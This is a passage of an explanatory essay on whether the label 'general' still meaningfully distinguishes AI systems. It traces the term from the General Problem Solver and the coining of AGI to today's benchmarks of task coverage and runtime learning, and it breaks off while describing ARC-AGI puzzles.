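# Whether "General" Still Distinguishes AI Systems

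## What "general" was coined to separate

In artificial intelligence research, a general system is one that can handle many different kinds of task. Its opposite, narrow AI, is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers have drawn this contrast since the 1950s. The label artificial general intelligence, or AGI, first appeared in 1997 and spread in the following decade. It refers to AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, but definitions differ so much that the term is unclear unless the speaker defines it.

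For most of this history every working system was narrow, so nobody needed the word "general" to tell them apart. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed that. By late 2026 a single model can prove a theorem that mathematicians had left open and then draft a shopping list. If "general" only means "does many things", such a model qualifies, and so did much weaker ones before it. Yet *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks AGI may have arrived, while Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, still does not consider today's machines general. It is therefore unclear what calling a system general now tells us about it. The people who brought the word into the field each used it to draw a distinction, but not all of them drew the same one.

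### The General Problem Solver and McCarthy's complaint

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw first developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 from the Logic Theory Machine, an earlier program that proved theorems in one system of logic. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) gave two reasons for the name. GPS was meant to handle a wide range of tasks, and much of the program did not depend on which task it was working on.

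The designers managed this by splitting the program in two. A core dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators", and a separate "task environment" supplied the details of logic or whatever subject the problem involved. Given an object and a target, the core compared them, picked out a difference, looked up in a table which operators affected that kind of difference, and tried one. If the operator did not fit the object, the core set a subgoal of changing the object to fit. Newell's worked example turns "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, and one half has an "if" where the target has an "or". The logic environment contains operators for both repairs, and the core never has to refer to logic.

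GPS was general in its design, but the 1963 version that Newell documented had finished task environments for only two kinds of problem. One was logic and the other was the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat has to ferry both groups over a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. A programmer had to write each environment by hand. The one for logic took up about 2,100 words of computer memory, against 4,700 for the core, and the manual has a long list of what a programmer must supply before GPS can start on anything new. The textbook chapter *GPS* describes the vision as one program for any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem", and the program's generality depended heavily on that condition.

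GPS did not get much further. Sacerdoti, reviewing later work on automatic planning, wrote that such all-purpose strategies were too weak in practice for problems of any real complexity. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, had a more fundamental objection. He thought that most problems are not a matter of transforming one expression into another, and that most of the knowledge people use to solve them cannot be expressed as rules of that form. But he credited GPS as the first system to separate the handling of goals and subgoals from the subject matter.

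McCarthy had made generality the subject of his Turing Award lecture in 1971. In his draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), he described some researchers as writing programs for particular intellectual activities, such as chess or theorem proving, and others as studying particular mechanisms, such as tree search. He thought both were worthwhile, but that the field also had to work towards a general artificial intelligence that "can tackle any problem doable by a human". He never got the lecture into a form he was willing to publish. Fifteen years later he wrote a replacement, also titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986), and reported that the problem was almost as unsolved as before.

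The later text is the more useful of the two because it describes the problems that a lack of generality causes for programmers. A small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with the data structures. Nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a medical program with many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill. MYCIN could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. A person who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to conclude from silence that two cars missed each other. MYCIN could use its rules only in the direction its programmers had foreseen. McCarthy was therefore asking how many uses a program could make of the knowledge it contained, while Newell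 looked at how little of a program depended on the task.

Neither approach produced a general system, and the famous success of the 1990s was a machine that only played chess. On 11 May 1997, the date given in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, IBM's Deep Blue won the last game of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, making the final score 3.5 to 2.5. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine could evaluate 200 million positions a second, but it also relied on knowledge of chess. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996. Campbell, a member of the IBM team, says in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that they then doubled the size of the system and put a lot more knowledge about good and bad positions into special-purpose hardware. That knowledge was of no use for playing other games, or even for talking about chess. IBM points out that the underlying technology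 later helped with drug discovery and financial risk, but engineers, not Deep Blue, applied it to those problems.

### The naming of AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared the same year in a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used it for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud contrasted them with ordinary information technology, which makes engineers, planners and soldiers more productive but still needs them. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and he thought this had always limited how fast states could arm. Without that limit,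 a government could order a fully automated war machine into action without delay or resistance. The standard is demanding, because a system that could run nine tenths of a weapons factory would fail it if the rest still needed people.

Ben Goertzel, who made the term popular, learned of Gubrud's paper only years afterwards. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he had long privately called what he wanted to build "real AI", and that he took his doctorate in mathematics partly to get away from the narrow AI then popular in computer science departments. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is also real in its own way, so he emailed friends for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company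 DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book's publication to 2005, but the usual date is 2007. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also dates his popularising of the term to 2007.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same idea, and Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, explains why the editors chose "general" instead. The opposite of strong is weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems and a strange word for Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel, who popularized the term, also acknowledged its weakness, writing that no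 real system will ever be totally general and that one can say only that some are more general than others.

The name soon came into use outside the book. Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a regular conference series began in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel admits one of his main aims was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He also says the workshop showed him how many researchers had been hiding such ambitions for fear of what colleagues would think. The conferences were deliberately open to all methods, so participants shared a goal but not necessarily a method.

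Some people in the field took the new term as a criticism. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, remembers AGI as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects such as Deep Blue had drawn too much effort into single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI research then, calls the term "a pejorative" in the same article. In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited aims, even though many of those aims, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

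Goertzel's account partly supports hers. His private name for his own work, "real AI", suggests some scorn for everyone else's, though he kept that off the cover of the book. He also recalls scorn in the other direction, saying that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked of building thinking machines for "a nutcase". In both accounts, the label separated researchers by what they were trying to build. It could not have separated their systems, because nobody had yet built a general one.

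### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is gibberish.

The first stage of making a model is pretraining. A training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, feeds in the opening, and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the penalty, shifts all the weights slightly, and moves on to more text. A full training run covers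 trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in any rules of French or chess, but the collection contains French recipes and annotated chess games, and the penalty on those passages falls only if the weights come to capture something about French and chess.

Language models are hard to place in the old contrast between narrow and general systems. Predicting the next word is a single task, just as choosing a chess move is, so a language model looks narrow if judged by its pretraining. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, replies that this task is special because doing it well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and because people can ask the resulting model an open-ended range of things. He also distinguishes breadth from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, in his sense, already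 general. One can dispute whether that is enough for AGI. Still, the broadest systems anyone has built grew out of work on one well-defined task, which lends some support to Bryson.

After pretraining, a model only continues text, and a likely continuation of a question is another question. So developers train it further, starting with examples of good answers. Then people, or other models standing in for them, rate one answer above another, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task whose result a program can check, such as a math problem with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. A model's strengths partly reflect the choice of these tasks.

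All of that happens during training, when the weights are changing. Ordinary use of the finished model, at runtime, doesn't change them. The model outputs its probabilities, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Apart from its weights, the model can use only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text and other input it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's request, any attached documents, and the conversation so far. Suppose a user explains the house rules of a family card game on Monday. The model may follow them perfectly for the rest of that conversation, but in a new conversation on Tuesday it won't have them unless the user, or software acting for the user, puts them back into the window.

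This is a large change from the symptoms McCarthy listed. In 1986, a small addition to what a program could do often meant rewriting it, whereas a user can now type a sentence to request something the developers never thought of. How well the model will do it is less certain, so "general" can mean either that a model accepts many kinds of requests or that it carries them out well.

### Two senses, and a test

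Suppose one model has trained on a thousand board games and plays them all well, while a second has trained on only a dozen. A designer invents a new game and gives both models the rulebook. The first makes illegal moves and is no better after fifty practice games. The second plays legally from the start and, after ten practice games, gives the designer a decent contest.

The first model has far more task coverage, the range of tasks a system performs well once trained. The second is better at runtime learning, which is how well and how efficiently a system picks up unfamiliar tasks while in use. A model that needs ten practice games learns more efficiently than one that needs ten thousand. If the developers of the first model add the new game to its training, its coverage grows by one game, but it may be no better than before at learning the next. Task coverage and runtime learning can be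 hard to tell apart from outside. If the new game had been draughts with the pieces renamed, the first model might have played it well without learning anything, and only someone who knew the training data could tell.

Earlier writers had little reason to separate wide coverage from runtime learning. *agi (disambiguation)* quotes an early definition of Goertzel's that requires a system, among other things, to handle many kinds of complex problem in different settings and to master problems it "didn't know about at the time of [its] creation". In people these abilities come together, because someone who can do many things has had to learn most of them. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, has observed that the differences between definitions of AGI once seemed like they might not matter much in practice. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee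 and then a human, they would have met the various definitions at about the same time. Training on most of the text that people have written can instead produce systems with very wide coverage whose runtime learning lags behind.

Whether either sense of "general" is still worth having a word for depends on whether the word discriminates among AI systems. A term discriminates if it applies to some real systems but not others, and knowing which tells you something more about them. "Warm-blooded" discriminates among animals because only some are warm-blooded, and knowing which tells you roughly how much an animal of a given size has to eat. "Mortal" fails because every animal is mortal, and "first described on a Tuesday" fails because it tells you nothing else about the animal.

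When Legg suggested the name in 2002, every existing system was narrow, so "general" could no more distinguish between them than "mortal" can distinguish between people. Today, in the sense of task coverage, the term separates language models from chess engines, and a buyer can use it to tell which of them can take a request that nobody planned for. But it doesn't separate the leading language models from each other, because they are all general in this sense. This is one reason some people argue that the term has outlived its use. In the sense of runtime learning, it is much less clear whether today's models are general, or whether success with one unfamiliar game predicts success with the next.

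People also infer things from the word "general" without noticing. If we hear that someone proves theorems for a living, we assume they can follow the rules of noughts and crosses, and we are almost always right, but the same inference needs checking when it is about a language model.

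## General as covering many tasks after training

Programmers build a chess engine specifically to play chess. The developers of the first large language models trained them to predict the next token of text, without specifically aiming to build a translator, a calculator or a programmer. The models learned those skills because having them improves prediction.

### How predicting text turns into doing tasks

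Suppose the training text includes a café receipt that lists three coffees at £2.40 each, followed by the word "total". A model that has learned only that receipts end in a price must spread its probability over many prices. If it gives the right one a probability of one in a thousand, its penalty is about 6.9. A model that can multiply puts nearly all its probability on £7.20, so its penalty is close to zero. Similarly, knowing Spanish lowers the penalty on a sentence that begins "The Spanish for butterfly is", and knowing a half-written program's purpose lowers the penalty on its next line.

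Models also lower the penalty by memorising passages that turn up often. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A model that stored each answer separately would use up many of its weights and still fail on any sum missing from the collection. A single procedure for adding covers them all. Training may not find that procedure, but a step towards it reduces the penalty on many passages at once.

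This also explains some of the gaps in what models can do. A model learns a skill in training only to the extent that the skill helps it predict the text, and the web contains a lot of French but very little about how hard you can squeeze an egg before it breaks.

The breadth became obvious in 2020, when OpenAI researchers tested GPT-3 on a wide range of language tasks with no extra training for any of them. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) dates the arrival of AGI to the paper reporting those results. He overstates them when he says GPT-3 outdid models trained specially for those tasks, since it beat some of those models and fell well short of others. He is more accurate when he points out that earlier landmarks each did one thing, such as AlphaGo, which played Go, and AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins, and that the open-endedness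 of language models surprised even their makers.

It is less clear how much of current models' breadth still arises without task-specific work. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes the later stages of development as piecemeal. Progress got harder once developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model handle a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, they may now have to find or generate a lot of data on it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To get a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng points out that people generalise to more tasks with far less text and practice.

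Ng's account might lead one to expect uneven progress, with models improving only where developers had been working. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for this pattern in more than 6,000 workplace tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, using over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. They found little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks and much evidence of broad, steady improvement. This doesn't refute Ng, because developers who add hundreds of chosen tasks at a time would also produce broad improvement. The study also included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly address, which leaves out the websites and page layouts where Ng sees problems.

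### The claim that generality has already arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the models of the day were already general in five ways. The models covered any topic that people had written about online. They did many kinds of task, from summarising to customer support. They worked with images as well as text, and in some cases with sound. They handled dozens of languages, and could translate between pairs that had no example translations in the training data. Users could also teach them a task in the prompt by describing it or giving a few examples. The essay's example is a made-up word, "equiantonyms", for opposites with the same number of letters, such as love and hate.

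The first four of these are forms of task coverage. The fifth, in-context learning, belongs with runtime learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give it special weight because it extends a model's range beyond its training text to whatever a user can describe. They admit that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but they compare them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, yet it was the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer.

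Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, replied within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google raised a more specific objection in *Position* (2023). They agreed that generality is crucial but wanted performance measured as well. They argued that if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, its generality is not yet enough.

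Defining generality as covering many tasks requires some minimum standard of performance. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything accepts every request, but nobody would call it general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also set a standard, since they say that the models perform "competently". The two sides therefore agree on what kind of property generality is, but disagree about how well a system must do a task for it to count.

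Agüera y Arcas restated the argument in September 2026, when Musser interviewed him about OpenAI's announcement. He now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that human language doesn't work like this, since people who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clear division between language and reasoning, and today's models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

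His position has become more popular. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California San Diego that four academics there also say, in an invited comment in Nature, that AGI has arrived. But the first language models already meet his standard, so calling a system "general" in his sense doesn't show any progress since then.

### Scales and scores

Researchers have tried to record that progress by turning coverage into a scale. The best-known threshold is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition at least suggests money as a measure. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They add that a system only realises economic value once somebody deploys it, and a law or public outcry could prevent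 deployment without making the system less able.

Morris and colleagues, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier, propose a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows are levels of performance, measured for most of the scale against adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, that means only fluent, literate adults. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The columns, narrow and general, describe breadth. Deep Blue counts as Exceptional Narrow AI and AlphaFold as Superhuman Narrow AI. To earn a general rating, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks,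 so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI.

The grid deals well with the dispute over whether an early, weak system can be general, as ENIAC was, because it allows a system to be general and still perform poorly. It is coarser about breadth, with only two categories, narrow and general. The general column also requires metacognitive abilities such as learning new skills, so it doesn't measure only how many tasks a system covers.

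Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide breadth more finely. Above a zero for systems that can do nothing, they have five degrees:

- G.1, one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2, a family of closely related tasks
- G.3, several domains that call for different cognitive abilities
- G.4, most domains of human cognitive work
- G.5, all of them

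They put AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although the later model could operate a browser and scores higher on their other three scales (autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals). The breadth scale therefore separates chatbots from cars and Go programs, but not one chatbot from another. The models of late 2026 have arguably reached G.4, depending on which domains are on the list and what counts as operating "successfully" in them.

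*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scoring. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores two OpenAI models on ten abilities. Each ability counts for 10% of the total and is divided into smaller skills with sample tests. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results.

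| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

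Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is why a chatbot that learns a card game on Monday has forgotten it on Tuesday. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the systems people now argue about have no official score. The method is also limited by its standard, which is what a well-educated adult knows. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved famous conjectures could not score any higher there.

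### Nine perfect scores and a zero

A system that scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and zero on the other has an average of 90%. Another common way to combine the scores is the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the tenth root. Because one score is zero, the system's geometric mean is 0%. A second system that scores 50% on every ability gets 50% by either method. The first system is therefore far more general than the second by the ordinary average, but not general at all by the geometric mean.

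The averages disagree because the ordinary average lets a surplus in one ability make up for a shortage in another, while the geometric mean mostly doesn't. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If the first system's missing ability improves from zero to 1%, its ordinary average rises from 90% to 90.1%, while its geometric mean rises from zero to 63%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the ordinary average flatters current models. General intelligence, in his view, requires adequate ability in every essential area, because weak memory or reasoning holds back everything that relies on it. He works with a family of averages. To calculate one, raise each score to some power p, take the ordinary average of the results, and then undo the power by taking the p-th root. When p is 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the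 geometric mean, and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Rather than choose one value of p, Fourati averages the answer over all values from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the total in the table.)

This is a sensible compromise between two extremes, but a score of zero would still reduce half the calculation to zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny floor, a millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean therefore comes out at 16%, when strictly it is 0%. The 16% depends on the size of the floor. With one zero among ten abilities, a floor a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean to about 8%. Fourati also tries raising only GPT-5's memory storage score, from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average gains three points, while the geometric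 mean rises from 16% to about 55%.

As outside support, he notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles of which the strongest version of GPT-5 solved about 18%. I would not give this comparison much weight, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human proficiency are different quantities and can be close by accident.

Which average better measures generality depends on which ability is missing. An accomplished deaf adult might have full marks on nine abilities and zero on auditory processing, but it would be absurd to say that this person lacks general intelligence. Someone who can no longer form lasting memories may have the same ten scores in a different order, yet would struggle to hold almost any job. Both averages give these two people the same score because neither accounts for which abilities the others rely on. *Artificial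 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about progress with the example of a system that beats humans in 80% of domains, which may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the remaining 20%.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to the Levels of AGI grid from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile with a separate score for each of ten faculties instead of an average. The faculties differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues and include attention, learning and social cognition. For each one, they would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of the people the system beats. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, partly because several of the faculties still lack good tests.

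A profile shows a buyer where a system is weak, which a single number hides, but it still needs a threshold. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but most people are below the median on at least one, so most people would fail this test.

### How much paid work models can do

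The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*) directly measures how much paid work AI agents can do, rather than abilities such as working memory, which are further from what an employer pays for. It contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the human work behind them at more than 6,000 hours. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An AI agent receives the brief and must produce the finished work, which human evaluators compare with what a paid professional delivered. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. Center for AI Safety's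 *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. By July 2026 the top rate was 16.1%, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

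Each of these agents attempted projects in all the fields. Manus was as general in 2025 as Claude Fable 5.2 is now, in the sense of accepting many kinds of request, but the share of work done to a professional standard rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. This is good evidence for the view of Morris and colleagues that breadth means little without a level of performance. It also shows that a coverage score can distinguish between leading models when the word "general" applies to all of them.

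The automation rate counts small and large projects equally, so it does not measure the share of freelance income, let alone of the economy, that AI can take over. Scale AI, which helped to create the index, reports that the median project takes about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. The mean value is $600, so a few large projects account for much of the total value. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief and a price. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, see this as the main limitation. Most jobs are not a series of self-contained projects, so even a very high score would not show that AI can do a whole job.

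The index also sets a harsh standard by comparing the agent with an architect on the architecture projects and with an animator on the animation. No single person could do well across all 23 fields, and by this measure Claude Fable 5.2 very probably has wider coverage than any person. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "human-level" from "economy-level" AI for this reason. Their test measures whether a system has the abilities of one educated adult, while the standard in OpenAI's charter is closer to being able to replace most of the workforce. A model can exceed one of these standards in some areas and fall far short of the other.

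### Endless lists, chosen weights and bundles of programs

All of these measures score a sample of tasks. Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, so they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people are inconsistent too, and they don't set an exact figure.

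A longer list of tasks would not settle the matter, because someone still has to decide what counts as one task. Translation can be a single entry or a hundred, one for each pair of languages, and splitting it up makes every language model look more general. The weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability 10% to prioritise breadth, which is reasonable but does not follow from the data. If memory storage counted for nothing, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 63%. If it counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest, the score would be 32%. A law firm might prefer the first weighting if it gives a model one document at a time, and the second if it needs the model to remember last month's cases.

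A more basic objection is that a collection of narrow programs could also cover many tasks. If a company bought ten thousand of them, including a chess engine, a tax calculator and a French translator, and put a menu in front of them, the bundle could score very well on a fixed list of tasks. Most people would still hesitate to call it general, but it is hard to explain why in terms of coverage alone. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should consider what a system can do, not how it does it, so they can't disqualify the bundle because of its parts. Burnell and colleagues go further and recommend testing whole systems with their built-in tools, on the grounds that developers often don't disclose the parts and that the human brain has modules too. They admit that this is awkward, since it is a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed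 them a calculator.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would reject the bundle. They say that even a single model trained on many tasks remains narrow if it is confined to tasks its engineers had in mind. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about language models. He concedes that they cover a wide range of tasks, but says that making them larger only yields "broader narrow intelligence", partly because a model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem. That demand seems excessive, since a human brain does not take on a new structure to do arithmetic. Ng's account of developers building practice environments task by task supports the complaint better. Those environments resemble the hand-written task environments of the General Problem Solver, although a language model keeps what it has practised in one set of weights, where one skill may help another.

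Coverage can still expose a weakness in the bundle, because real requests often combine tasks. Someone might ask for a translation of a French lease and an estimate, in yen, of what it would cost to leave three months early. That takes translation, an understanding of contracts, arithmetic and an exchange rate, in the right order. Even a hundred programs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and nobody will write a menu entry for each. Something has to work out which programs to use and what to pass from one to the next. If it can do that for requests nobody planned for, it is the general part of the system, and the programs are its tools. A language model with tools works roughly this way, which is why Agüera y Arcas can count such tools in the model's favour without having to count the bundle as general.

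But engineers can also prepare a system for combinations of tasks if they know which ones will be tested. To distinguish a general system from a large collection of narrow skills, an examiner has to set tasks the builders did not anticipate, so that the result depends on how the system performs without specific preparation.

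## General as learning new tasks during use

A list of tasks can't include ones that nobody has anticipated, so researchers who want to measure how well a system learns have looked for definitions that don't depend on a list. The two best known come from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007 and from François Chollet in 2019. Neither can be calculated exactly, but Chollet's led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The top score on the newest test rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

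### Reward across every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe an agent that takes turns with an environment. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

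- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze, or noughts and crosses against a particular opponent.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with rewards scaled so that the total in each is at most 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
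- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum, which is larger for simpler environments. If one program is ten bits longer than another, its environment counts for 1,024 times less.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

Suppose two identical-looking boxes each have a left and a right button, and an agent gets ten presses per box. One box gives a reward of 0.1 for each left press and nothing for right presses. The other does the reverse. Any fixed sequence of presses earns a total of 1 across the two boxes. An agent that starts on the left and switches if it gets nothing earns 1 from one box and 0.9 from the other, where it uses up one press finding out which box it has.

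Now suppose someone paints the left-paying box red and the other blue. An agent built with the rule "red left, blue right" earns 2 without learning anything, and Legg and Hutter's formula ranks it above the agent that had to learn which side pays. The formula counts reward regardless of how the agent earned it, so it measures performance. Learning matters because E contains a huge number of environments that look alike at the start, and an agent can't be prepared for all of them.

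This definition is close to a coverage score with an endless list of tasks. It weights tasks by simplicity, but the weights still depend on somebody's choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies with the language. No procedure can compute K for every environment, either. The definition is more useful for describing a perfectly general agent than for testing a chatbot.

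### Skill relative to preparation

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that measuring skill was a mistake, for much the same reason that the painted boxes cause trouble. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they have chosen. The result says a lot about the developers' preparation and little about how well the system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

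generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures all three quantities against the length of the shortest program that does the task to the required standard. Priors are the share of that program that the system has before it starts practising. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that the shortest solution to the practice examples does not provide. It is zero if that solution also works in the test. The full formula averages over the courses of practice that would bring the system up to standard, then over a chosen scope of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

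Suppose two systems end up playing a new board game equally well, and its generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first started with 0.8 of the solution built in and needed 0.1 of experience, so its score on Chollet's measure is 0.5 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.56. The second started with 0.2 and needed 0.3, so its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1, which is nearly twice as high. Legg and Hutter's measure would score the two systems nearly the same on this game.

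These quantities also depend on shortest programs, so a tester cannot calculate them for a real model. Chollet dealt with this by holding them roughly constant. If every puzzle needs only very basic knowledge, comes with a few examples and follows a rule the solver hasn't met, differences in score should mostly reflect differences in learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop and which now runs the tests, shortens the definition of AGI further, to a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

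### Puzzles with a handful of examples

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle has a few pairs of input and output grids, at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the same unstated rule turns the input into the output in every pair. For example, the rule might make objects fall as if under gravity, or remove everything but the largest shape. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the output grid with every cell correct. The puzzles draw only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object stays in one piece when it moves.

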